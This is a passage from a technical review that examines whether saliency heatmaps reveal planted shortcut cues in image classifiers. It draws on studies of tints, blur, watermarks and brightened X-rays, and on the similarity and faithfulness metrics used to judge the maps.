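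Adebayo and colleagues compare the heatmap with an ideal heatmap in which only the planted cue is bright. They use structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. It is usually computed in small windows and averaged. For a window $u$ of one picture and the matching window $v$ of the other,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v + c_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + c_2)}{(\mu_u^2 + \mu_v^2 + c_1)(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + c_2)}$$

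where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{uv}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical pictures score 1. Adebayo and colleagues read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their justification is that two pictures of random noise score below 0.00023 and two natural images below 0.005. That may be too low a bar for two heatmaps of the same X-ray, which can both contain the outline of the hand.

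SSIM gives low scores to grainy heatmaps when the cue is large. Inside the cue the ideal heatmap is flat, so $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_{uv}$ are zero, and the variance term of the formula reduces to $c_2/(\sigma_u^2 + c_2)$. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual $c_2$ is 0.0009, so a heatmap with the right average brightness and a standard deviation of 0.1 would score only 0.08. Gradient maps are often grainy, so one that covers the cue evenly apart from the grain would count as a failure.

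Small cues have the opposite problem. The ideal heatmap for a hospital tag is black nearly everywhere, and a completely black heatmap would have an SSIM of 1 in every window that misses the tag. The same SSIM value can therefore mean different things for a tag and for a blurred background.

### Scores that need no mask

For their lightness cue, Clark and colleagues give up on position. Their network receives hue, lightness and saturation as its three input channels, and they measure relative importance on lightness:

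$$\mathrm{RIL} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i^{L}|}{\sum_i \frac{1}{3}\left(|a_i^{H}| + |a_i^{L}| + |a_i^{S}|\right)}$$

A value of 1 means that lightness gets an average share of the score, and 3 means that it gets all of it. Both sums run over all positions, so shuffling the heatmap's pixels would not change the value, which reflects what the model measures rather than where in the image it does so. A similar value for red would be 3 for the four-pixel tint model with either method, correctly identifying red as the channel that matters. But it would also be 3 for the contrast model, and blur and texture have no input channel.

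The picture also affects this score. Suppose a linear model gives equal weight to all three channels, and hue and saturation both average 0.5. With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, the same model gets a relative importance on lightness of 0.75 for a dark picture with an average lightness of one third, and 1.2 for a light picture with an average of two thirds. A high value for light pictures is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and it is more useful to compare differently trained models on the same pictures.

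Adebayo and colleagues also compare models this way, by computing the SSIM between two heatmaps of the same image, one from a model that relies on the cue and one from a normal model. For images without the cue, they call this score the cause-for-concern measure. A high score means that an inspector who has only such images is unlikely to notice that anything is wrong. For images with the cue, they call it the false alarm measure. A high score then means that the normal model's map looks much like the reliant model's, so an inspector could wrongly suspect the normal model. Both comparisons would work for a tint.

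Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, use a larger comparison group of 12 normal networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. Let $z$ be the suspect model's heatmap for an image and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the normal models' heatmaps. The anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which uses another neural network's features to estimate how different two pictures look to people. A score near 1 means that the suspect model's map differs from the normal maps about as much as they differ from one another. Denain and Steinhardt average the score over 50 images and count a model as detected if its average is higher than every normal model's. A thirteenth normal model would score highest by chance about one time in 13.

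This could work for a tint. If normal models' maps concentrate on the object and the suspect model's maps are flat, the score will be high. But the score doesn't show how the suspect model differs, and any other peculiarity of its training could also raise it. The method also requires a dozen comparable models known to be sound, and an engineer who has been given a single X-ray model doesn't have those.

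Denain and Steinhardt also test whether high anomaly scores pick out the images that contain the cue. For image-wide cues, this may be more useful than picking out pixels, because an inspector who sees that the high-scoring images are all warm-tinted has a clue to what the cue is.

### Overlap with a mask and faithfulness

People often assume that a heatmap is faithful to the model if it closely matches a mask. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) counts overlap with a mask as a measure of fidelity, alongside tests that alter the image and observe how the model responds.

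In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) argue that localization and faithfulness are separate properties. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumor on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They also trained some of the networks to make the Grad-CAM map change in the same way as the image when the image is flipped or cropped. They then compared the heatmaps with tumor masks drawn by radiologists, and ran three tests that alter the image.

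| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel lies in the tumor (pointing game) | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap in the tumor (relevance mass accuracy) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The deletion test erases pixels from the highest score to the lowest and records how the class probability falls. The insertion test restores them in the same order. Overlap with the tumor clearly improved, while the other tests moved in different directions. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, and the changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between groups of patients. But the distinction between overlap and faithfulness doesn't depend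 on these numbers, because earlier work had shown that a model can predict the tumor type in this dataset from information outside the tumor, so a faithful heatmap might well highlight something else.

Planted cues narrow the gap between the two properties because the labels are assigned by coin flip, so a model can be accurate only if it uses the cue. With a radiologist's mask, an accurate model might not use the marked region.

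For a tint, whether a heatmap is faithful depends on the size of the regions considered. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel contributes one part in 50,176 to the average color, so no single pixel changes the output much, although all of them together determine it. A faithful map could be completely blank if judged by single pixels, or completely filled if judged by large regions. The result of a deletion test similarly depends on what replaces the erased pixels. Replacing every pixel with black lowers the four-pixel model's output from 0.55 to 0, but replacing every pixel with the image's average color leaves it at 0.55.

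Clark and colleagues raise a further objection: faithfulness tests reward a heatmap for highlighting suppressors, which a model uses although they are not shortcuts.

### Is location enough?

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that heatmaps offer only location. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes saliency methods as ways to summarize where networks "look" for evidence. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle and colleagues, 2019), which applies that method to brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, states that the maps highlight contributing areas but not the underlying reason, such as shrinkage or a difference in shape. By this standard neither four-pixel heatmap is wrong, because the model uses all four pixels and both maps give each of them a score.

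The reply is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with using heatmaps to find unknown shortcuts. Böhle and colleagues themselves hope their maps will help discover unknown signs of disease. Location helps identify a shortcut when it leaves few candidates, as with a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. A map that covers the whole photograph leaves every property as a candidate, including the photograph's tint, sharpness and contents.

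The map that gives the object 82% of the credit is worse because it suggests a wrong answer. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Fel warns that people have to guess which features in the highlighted area a model uses, and that they may guess wrong. Here, they would naturally guess the object. There is some evidence that heatmaps encourage this guess. In a user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps named parts such as legs, tails and outlines as important to the classifier more often than those who saw none, and named color and background less often.

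Zhou and colleagues recommend that before examining the real model, developers train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their heatmaps highlight it. A tint has no specific region to check, but developers could still compare heatmaps from the model trained to use the tint with those from a sound model. If the two sets look the same, developers can't rely on that method to rule out a tint.

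## Do heatmaps reveal blur, hue or brightness planted in part of the image?

Heatmaps sometimes reveal such cues, but not reliably enough for an inspector to depend on them. The evidence comes mainly from Zhou and colleagues, who planted cues in photographs of birds, and from Adebayo and colleagues, who planted them in X-rays and in photographs of dogs. Both studies confined every cue to part of the image, with blur that stopped at a border and a hue shift that stayed inside a stripe, so neither tested a cue that covers the whole image.

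### Birds with blurred edges and dimmed centers

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 new photographs of each species in the four pairs that a ResNet-34 most often confused, such as Brandt's and pelagic cormorants. They modeled their cues on accidents that happen during data collection. A moving camera can blur a photograph, artificial light can change its brightness, and a faulty conversion between color formats can shift its hue.

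The blur affected everything outside a circle. The dimming was strongest at the center and faded toward the edge of a circle. In the hue stripe, the shift rose and then fell from top to bottom, and in the noise stripe, random colors replaced a small share of the pixels. The watermark was the text "IMG" with four random digits, at a random place inside a fixed rectangle. The whole rectangle counted as the effective region, so highlighting its empty parts did not lower a heatmap's score.

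The experimenters drew heatmaps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. When labels were assigned by coin flip, nearly all of each heatmap's score should have fallen inside the effective region. They checked this on the 70 of their 100 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

No method consistently placed close to 100% of its score in the planted region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. A map of random scores would have placed 40% there. An average pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside, a difference that someone inspecting the map might well notice. But 31% of the score still fell on pixels that carried no information about the label by themselves. Some of that score may be legitimate when the cue is a dimmed center, but not when it is a watermark.

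The average also conceals how strongly SHAP's success depended on the type of cue. Zhou and colleagues therefore considered SHAP hard to trust on real data, where nobody knows the type in advance. In their later tests, the clearest good results came from SHAP with the watermark. Those results are the least encouraging for detecting a tint, because a watermark is an object with a location and so resembles a tint less than the other cues do.

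### Pictures without the cue

In these experiments, only the positive pictures had the cue, so the correct heatmap for a negative picture would highlight the place where the cue could have been. The maps were worse at this than at highlighting the cue in positive pictures. Zhou and colleagues write in the published paper that the methods "often" detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. They had written "consistently" in an earlier workshop version, so there were probably some exceptions.

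They offer two explanations. The network may look for a watermark and answer "negative" by default when it finds none, in which case no particular part of the image produces the answer. Also, a method like LIME, which covers patches of the image, can hide a watermark but can't add one, so covering an empty corner changes little and the corner gets a low score.

The second explanation should also apply to color, because covering a patch of an ordinary photograph doesn't give the patch a shifted hue. It is less clear that the explanation applies to blur, because a flat patch has no fine detail. A network that detects blur might register the patch as blurred, and its output could change.

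This weakness matters because an inspector often wants to know why a model cleared a patient. If it did so because a cue was missing, the heatmap may highlight something else and mislead the inspector about the reason.

### Do the maps follow the network's reliance?

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the heatmaps changed when the network's use of the cue changed. They saved each network at several points during training and drew heatmaps for each version. As a network learns the cue, its accuracy rises, and the share of the score inside the effective region should rise too. This share rose most consistently for SHAP with the watermark. For the other methods and cues, the rise was slight or the results were too noisy to show a clear trend.

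This is perhaps their most damaging result. The effective region stays the same size throughout training, so its size can't explain the lack of a trend. If the attribution percentage hardly changes while a network goes from ignoring the blur to relying on it, the percentage for the finished network is a poor measure of how much that network relies on the blur.

The experimenters used another 100 networks to test the strength of the cue, keeping the effective region fixed and varying the change inside it over five levels. The blur's standard deviation went from 2 to 10 pixels, the dimming from 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the watermark's lettering from 7 to 15 pixels. As long as the network relies on the cue, a good heatmap should highlight it at every level. SHAP did better with larger watermarks, but the other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend. None of the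 methods found faint cues reliably. As the workshop version points out, faint cues matter most, because people can often spot the obvious ones by looking through the training pictures.

The last test used the 120 networks for which the birds could be partly informative. Half had to distinguish similar species and half had to distinguish very different ones, such as a tern and a crow. By the Shapley calculation, the cue's share of the credit may fall as the birds become more useful. SHAP's scores for the watermark clearly fell. The plain gradient stayed within the expected range for the watermark, but only on pictures that had one. The other cues didn't show this pattern, and whether the two species looked alike made no clear difference.

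Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch concerning, but it is weaker evidence than the training test. Their calculation divides a network's accuracy over a whole dataset between two groups of pixels, while SHAP divides the network's output for one picture among all its pixels. The two can therefore disagree even if both are correct.

### A blurred background in X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They chose the methods that had ranked highest in their 2020 experiment, which used skies and bamboo forests as cues. This choice should have favored the heatmaps, although Zhou and colleagues dispute what the correct maps were in that experiment.

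The X-rays were grayscale images of 299 by 299 pixels, with 12,282 of hands and 5,778 of knees for training. The experimenters trained five networks for each condition. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the heatmaps and the ideal map, in which only the cue is bright.

| Pictures | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
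| Hands | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knees | Tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Blur | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dogs | Tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The blur scores are far lower in every column, and the standard errors, typically 0.01 to 0.05, are much too small to explain the gap. Results for stripes were similar to those for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a visible cue that the inspector already suspects, but work poorly for a "non-visible" cue such as blur.

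The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, because SSIM penalizes grainy maps when the cue is large and rewards dark maps when the cue is small. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the heatmaps with pure noise in a toy task where the cue was a stripe, and the noise still scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map. A score of 0.65 for a tag may therefore be less impressive than it looks, and a score of 0.21 for a blurred background may be partly due to the measure.

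### False alarms

A useful heatmap should also leave a cue dark when the network ignores it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by pasting tags into pictures and drawing heatmaps for normal networks, which don't rely on the tag. The heatmaps' similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was still 0.41 to 0.63 for the X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dogs. With the plain gradient on dogs, the normal networks scored 0.76 and the networks that did rely on the tag scored 0.71, so judging by this score would wrongly single out the normal networks as the ones relying on the tag. SSIM tends to be higher for dark maps, which probably inflates all of these figures, but it should inflate them for both kinds of network.

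The main false alarm measure is the similarity between two heatmaps of the same picture with the cue, one from a normal network and one from a network that relies on the cue. Lower similarity is better, and the measure doesn't use the ideal map.

| Pictures | False alarm score, tag | False alarm score, blur |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| Knees | 0.45 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.58 |
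| Dogs | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.47 to 0.73 |

When a network depends on a blurred background, its heatmap looks more like a normal network's heatmap than like a map of the blur. This holds in all twelve cases, across four methods and three kinds of picture. The earlier scores for the tag showed the opposite in every case, with the reliant network's map closer to the ideal map than to a normal network's.

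But the false alarm scores for blur are no higher than those for the tag. The blur seems to change the heatmaps about as much as the tag does, without making them look like the blur. The same is true of pictures that lack the cue, where three of the methods had similarities of only 0.22 to 0.38 between blur-reliant and normal networks, weak by the experimenters' own guide. Guided Backpropagation had 0.64 to 0.71, so its maps depended less on which network they came from.

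These comparisons lack a reference level. Two normal networks with different starting weights would also have somewhat different heatmaps, and Adebayo and colleagues don't report how different. If the similarity between those heatmaps is also about 0.3, the blur doesn't explain the low scores. Even with a reference level, an engineer with a single network would have no second heatmap to compare.

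### Two sets of figures for the same blur

A more serious problem with the low blur scores is that another table in the paper's appendix gives much higher figures for the networks that rely on blur in hand X-rays. The paper doesn't define that table's label, "SISM-GT", but it appears to mean the similarity between the ideal map and a spurious model's heatmap of a spurious input. If so, the higher figures and the low scores measure the same quantity.

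| Hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, main results | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, "SISM-GT" | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Blur, main results | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, "SISM-GT" | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The two tables give similar figures for the tag but very different ones for the blur, where Guided Backpropagation is the worst method in one and the best in the other. If the higher figures are right, heatmaps match the blur about as well as the tag, and the reversal described above disappears for hand X-rays. The paper doesn't reconcile the two tables.

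They may use different ideal maps. The background of a hand X-ray is largely black, and blurring black pixels leaves them black. An ideal map that marks only the pixels that changed would therefore be much darker than one that marks the whole background, and a dark map is easier to match under SSIM. If this guess is right, it would explain the higher scores, but the heatmaps would be no more useful.

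The lower figures are better to cite because the paper's conclusions rest on them and they also cover knees and dogs. But the claim that heatmaps fail on blur in particular is less secure than the 0.13 to 0.21 range suggests. Zhou and colleagues' results support it only loosely, because they used a different measure and found weaknesses with every type of cue.

### Later tests with other cues

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, judged the earlier evidence inconclusive and ran a related test on chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart, planting a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. They didn't plant blur or color, so the test doesn't replicate the blur result, but it includes methods that Adebayo and colleagues left out.

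They considered only images in which adding the cue flipped the network's answer. Let $T$ be the 10% of pixels with the highest scores and $\phi$ the pixels that the cue changes. Their measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue that the top pixels cover:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|T \cap \phi|}{|\phi|}$$

Of the five methods Sun and colleagues applied to a standard ResNet-50, SHAP did best. It found the tag extremely well but did poorly on the lines. They attribute this to the fact that their version of SHAP works by hiding patches of the image. A small tag usually fits inside one patch, while a thin line crosses many. Guided Backpropagation scored similarly whether or not the network relied on the cue, which is consistent with its false alarms on hands and knees.

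SHAP also came first in the bird experiments, but the two results support each other less than the shared name suggests, because Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP, which doesn't hide patches. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking existing networks, but they got the most balanced results from Attri-Net, a network that produces a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on those maps. Attri-Net was the only method that made the bright lines recognizable to a person.

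Their measure wouldn't work for a much larger cue, since the top 10% of pixels can cover at most a fifth of a cue that fills half the image.

### From part of the image to all of it

The errors in these experiments don't carry over directly to a tint. 31% of SHAP's score counted as error because it fell outside the effective region, but a tint covers the whole image, so no part of the score can fall outside it. It remains unclear whether a person could recognize the tint from the map.

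Cues that cover the whole image are probably harder to recognize. A blurred border or a hue stripe has an edge, and a heatmap that brightens inside that edge gives the inspector a shape to investigate. She can then check the photograph and see that the stripe's color is odd. A uniform tint has no such contrast within the picture. The trouble with absent cues should also persist.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments with text hint at what happens when a cue is scattered. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. People often read a network's attention weights as a heatmap over words, but the cue barely stood out in them: these articles received 8.6% of the total weight and made up 7.9% of the words. Attention weights are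 a different tool from image heatmaps, so the parallel is only suggestive.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget et al. (2024) raise a similar concern about medical images. They suggest that a doctor can recognize a pacemaker highlighted by SHAP, but that SHAP may miss a shortcut such as a scanner's characteristic noise because it explains one image at a time. They did not test this with planted noise.

Cardozo and colleagues planted a small square, a stripe, and noise in every pixel as cues in two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart from the Integrated Gradients maps of 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on maps from the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

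| Cue | Flat shapes (dSprites) | 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Noise in every pixel | 71.7% | 98.7% |

The classifier did worst on the noise in both collections, but still much better than chance. On the 3D scenes it was 98.4% accurate even for pictures that had no noise and belonged to classes the noise had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use to identify which networks relied on a cue.

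So a heatmap can contain information about an image-wide cue that people can't read from it. This fits the X-ray results, where blur changed the maps without making them look like blur. The classifier can't yet be used to find unknown cues, because it needed 140 networks whose reliance on that same cue was already known. The shapes are also far simpler than photographs, and pixel noise is fine-grained, so it may affect gradients quite differently from a smooth change in color or brightness. Clark and colleagues' lightness experiment tests such a smooth change on real photographs.

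## Do heatmaps reveal a color or brightness change planted across the whole image?

Heatmaps mostly don't reveal a color or brightness change planted across the whole image. In the largest experiment, Clark and colleagues planted a lightness cue in photographs and found that the importance that heatmap methods gave to lightness depended mainly on how light the test picture was, and much less on what the network had learned. Smaller tests with brightened X-rays and colored digits gave more mixed results, and a few suggest that a heatmap can show color if it keeps the color channels separate.

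### Darkened animals and brightened vehicles

The 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and none showed both. To make a picture darker or lighter, Clark and colleagues used histogram matching, which gives each pixel a new lightness according to its rank. If $\ell$ is a pixel's old lightness, the new one is

$$\ell' = F_{\text{target}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{image}}(\ell)\bigr)$$

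Here $F_{\text{image}}(\ell)$ is the share of the picture's pixels that are no lighter than $\ell$, and $F_{\text{target}}^{-1}$ finds the lightness with the same rank in the target distribution. The targets are Beta distributions, whose density between 0 and 1 is

$$p(\ell) \propto \ell^{a-1}(1-\ell)^{b-1}$$

with $(a,b)$ equal to $(2,4)$ for a dark picture, $(3,3)$ for a neutral one and $(4,2)$ for a light one. The three distributions have nearly the same standard deviation, 0.18 or 0.19, so overall contrast hardly changes. Pixels also keep their order from darkest to lightest, so outlines survive. Neutral pictures all get the same distribution, which removes any natural difference in exposure between photographs of animals and photographs of vehicles.

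The change reaches almost every pixel and has no border, so it is much more like a tint than were the hue stripe and dimmed center in the bird photographs of Zhou and colleagues.

The networks were small, with three convolutional layers, and took hue, lightness and saturation as input channels. The networks trained on confounded data had clearly learned the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 96.8 on confounded test images to 64.3 on balanced ones.

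Clark and colleagues then made dark, neutral and light versions of every test picture and applied five heatmap methods: deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP-ε stays close to the basic method, while LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. For each heatmap, they computed the relative importance on lightness.

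In confounded training, a dark picture is evidence for an animal, and a light picture is equally good evidence for a vehicle. A score that reflected this should be higher for both dark and light pictures than for neutral ones, but only in networks trained this way.

### Scores that follow the picture

Four of the five methods instead gave lightness a lower score in dark pictures and a higher score in light pictures, after all three kinds of training. Using the picture's own channel values as the heatmap, without any network, produces the same pattern.

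Some of this is by design, since Integrated Gradients with a black baseline favors light pixels. A more serious problem is that, on the same test pictures, networks that relied on lightness as a shortcut had much the same scores as networks that had never seen lightness vary. An engineer who got a high lightness score on a light picture therefore couldn't tell whether the network relied on lightness.

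Deconvolution, one of the oldest methods in the group, was the exception and showed the pattern one would hope for. After confounded training, it scored lightness slightly but significantly higher in both dark and light pictures than in neutral ones. After balanced or baseline training, its scores did not differ noticeably between the three versions of a picture.

The effect would be hard to use in practice, though, because it was small and shows up only when someone compares dark, neutral and light versions of the same pictures. Anyone who does that already suspects that the network uses lightness, and could learn more by checking whether its answers change.

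The other methods were also somewhat sensitive to training. The gap between their scores for dark and light pictures was wider after confounded training, especially for LRP-αβ. Clark and colleagues therefore don't rule out that what a network has learned has some influence. The size of that influence is hard to judge because they present the lightness results as histograms and calculated the share of variation explained only for their watermark experiment.

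### What the lightness score leaves out

Besides the overall level of light, the lightness channel holds most of an image's outlines and shading, which is why people can recognize a dog in a black-and-white photograph. A network from baseline training needs this channel to recognize dogs and trucks, so its lightness score may already be substantial. A network that also uses the overall level of light might not score much higher, even if the heatmap method works well. The score can't distinguish use of the overall level from use of outlines and shading.

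The animals and vehicles still helped predict the labels, so even the confounded networks could use the lightness channel for more than detecting the planted change. Random labels, like those in the bird experiments, would have given a clearer test.

Because the score ignores position, it also doesn't show whether the heatmaps were evenly bright, traced outlines or were concentrated on the animal. Clark and colleagues didn't ask anyone to identify the cue from the heatmaps, so a person looking at them might have done better or worse than the score suggests.

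She also could not compute this score for most classifiers, because they take red, green and blue as inputs. Brightening a photograph generally raises all three, so no single channel isolates brightness. Using hue, lightness and saturation instead creates another problem, because hue is circular. Two nearly identical reds can have hue values close to 0 and close to 1, and a method that multiplies by the input value can treat them very differently. This affects the average that the lightness score is compared with.

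### The same pattern with a watermark

Clark and colleagues tested a localized cue, a translucent watermark logo near the top of cat and dog photographs. In confounded training the watermark appeared mostly on dogs, in balanced training it appeared on half of each class, and a third group of networks trained without it. The table shows the average relative importance on the watermark in cat pictures that had it.

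| Training | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermark | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same pictures had average scores between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in scores, depending on the method. Whether training had made the watermark informative (confounded training) or uninformative (balanced training) explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, scored 1.79 on the watermarked cats.

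Every method gave the watermark a higher score when it was informative. The difference between confounded and balanced training is small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for it. An engineer with only one network, however, can't compare it with a version trained on balanced data, so she learns little from a score of 1.9 if the watermark would have scored 1.7 in a harmless network.

In a well-known success from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures that a model had to classify as horses or cars. The watermark did turn out to predict the class, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the method might have highlighted it even if it had not.

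The bottom row of the table looks like their strongest evidence, but it needs careful interpretation. Networks that had never seen the watermark during training could not have learned to rely on it, yet their heatmaps highlighted it most. But the watermark did affect these networks, whose AUROC fell from 89.8 on clean pictures to 84.7 on the confounded test set. A heatmap that highlights the watermark could therefore correctly show that the watermark affects the output, but it would still be useless for finding out which networks had learned a shortcut.

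Because the logo's position is fixed, we can also test whether heatmaps show that it is missing. After confounded training, a missing logo is evidence for a cat, so a correct heatmap should highlight the empty space where the logo could have been. The averages there were 1.01 to 1.17, barely above an ordinary pixel. This agrees with the bird experiments, where heatmaps were worse at showing that a watermark was missing.

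### Storing white as zero

Image files normally store black as 0 and white as the highest value. Clark and colleagues reversed this for the watermark pictures and trained new networks. The reversal loses no information and doesn't change what the picture shows. The new networks learned the shortcut equally well, with an AUROC of 92.2 on confounded pictures and 78.2 on balanced ones.

With GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now scored lower when the watermark was present than when it was absent, after all three kinds of training. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal after confounded and balanced training. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark a higher score. So with three of the five methods, whether a light-colored shortcut stood out depended on an arbitrary choice about how to store white.

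The reversal leaves the strength of every edge unchanged, so edges can't explain why the scores of the first three methods fell. Clark and colleagues conclude that those methods respond mainly to the size of the pixel values, while the other two respond more to edges and other conspicuous structure. They did not repeat the reversal in the lightness experiment, but if the result carries over, dark pictures would get the higher lightness scores there.

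### How far the result extends

Both experiments used one simple kind of network, and neither included LIME or class activation maps. Clark and colleagues kept the default settings for every method, partly to match the 2019 watermark study. They argue that tuning a method until it highlights the right pixels is impossible in practice, since nobody knows the right pixels in advance. This is a good defense of the test as a guide to ordinary use, but better settings might still help.

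They also took absolute values before computing the scores, which removed signs that could have been useful when dark and light pictures indicate opposite answers.

### Brightened X-rays

A smaller experiment gave a more encouraging result. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups and brightened some of the X-rays in one group. A pixel with value $v$ between 0 and 255 became

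$$v' = 0.7\,v + 0.3 \times 255$$

They then tested the networks on unchanged X-rays and on X-rays that had all been brightened. They also trained the networks further, which made them less sensitive to the cue.

| Network | Accuracy, unchanged X-rays | Accuracy, brightened X-rays | Accuracy, brightened X-rays, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 75.1% | 46.3% | 74.2% |
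| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2% | 44.3% | 70.3% |

The corrected networks' results show that brightening leaves most of the useful information in the X-rays. The large drop before correction is therefore good evidence that the networks relied on brightness.

Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation placed much of their score on the background for the uncorrected VGG-16 and concentrated it on the hand after the correction. In this case, the maps seemed to follow what the network had learned. An inspector who saw a bright background in the heatmap would at least know that something was wrong, since the background of an X-ray contains no information about a child's age.

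The background may have stood out because it received most of the added light. Brightening adds $0.3 \times (255 - v)$ to a pixel with value $v$, which is 76.5 for a black pixel, 16.5 for a bright bone pixel with a value of 200, and nothing for a pure white one. Dreyer and colleagues call the cue unlocalized, but it is much stronger in some places than in others. A warm tint on a photograph of skin might be more even. The evidence also consists of example heatmaps. Dreyer and colleagues did not measure how much of the score fell on this cue, as they did for cues with a definite location.

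In the same study, Dreyer and colleagues also tested a nearly invisible cue, a text message hidden in the lowest bits of the color values in photographs of skin lesions. For VGG-16 they overwrote three bits, which changes a value by at most 7 steps out of 255. The network's accuracy was 76.2% on clean photographs and 34.9% on those with the message. Much of the heatmaps' score was again on the background, but this time an inspector looking there would see only ordinary skin.

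The correction depends on a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's internal activations that is meant to point from pictures without a cue toward pictures with it. Dreyer and colleagues computed such vectors in several ways and drew a heatmap for each. For the brightness cue, all the heatmaps highlighted the cue and looked alike, but this did not guarantee that the vectors represented brightness well. For VGG-16, the vector computed in one way had a similarity of over 90% to the true change in activations, while the others stayed below 60%.

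They also tried a correction that penalizes the network for using pixels inside a mask of the cue. For brightness, the mask has to cover the whole X-ray, including the hand, and VGG-16's accuracy on brightened X-rays stayed at 49.8%. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) treat slight color and brightness shifts from different scanners as "non-localizable" and use their automatic masks only for cues that have a location. To find affected images, they rank whole images by how strongly their activations point along a concept vector, which requires some known examples of the cue but not its location.

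### Colored digits and colored backgrounds

Color experiments often use MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a version in which each digit has its own color in the training pictures, while the colors are shuffled or reversed in the test pictures. A simple network classified 100% of the training pictures correctly but only 23% of the test pictures, so it had evidently relied on color.

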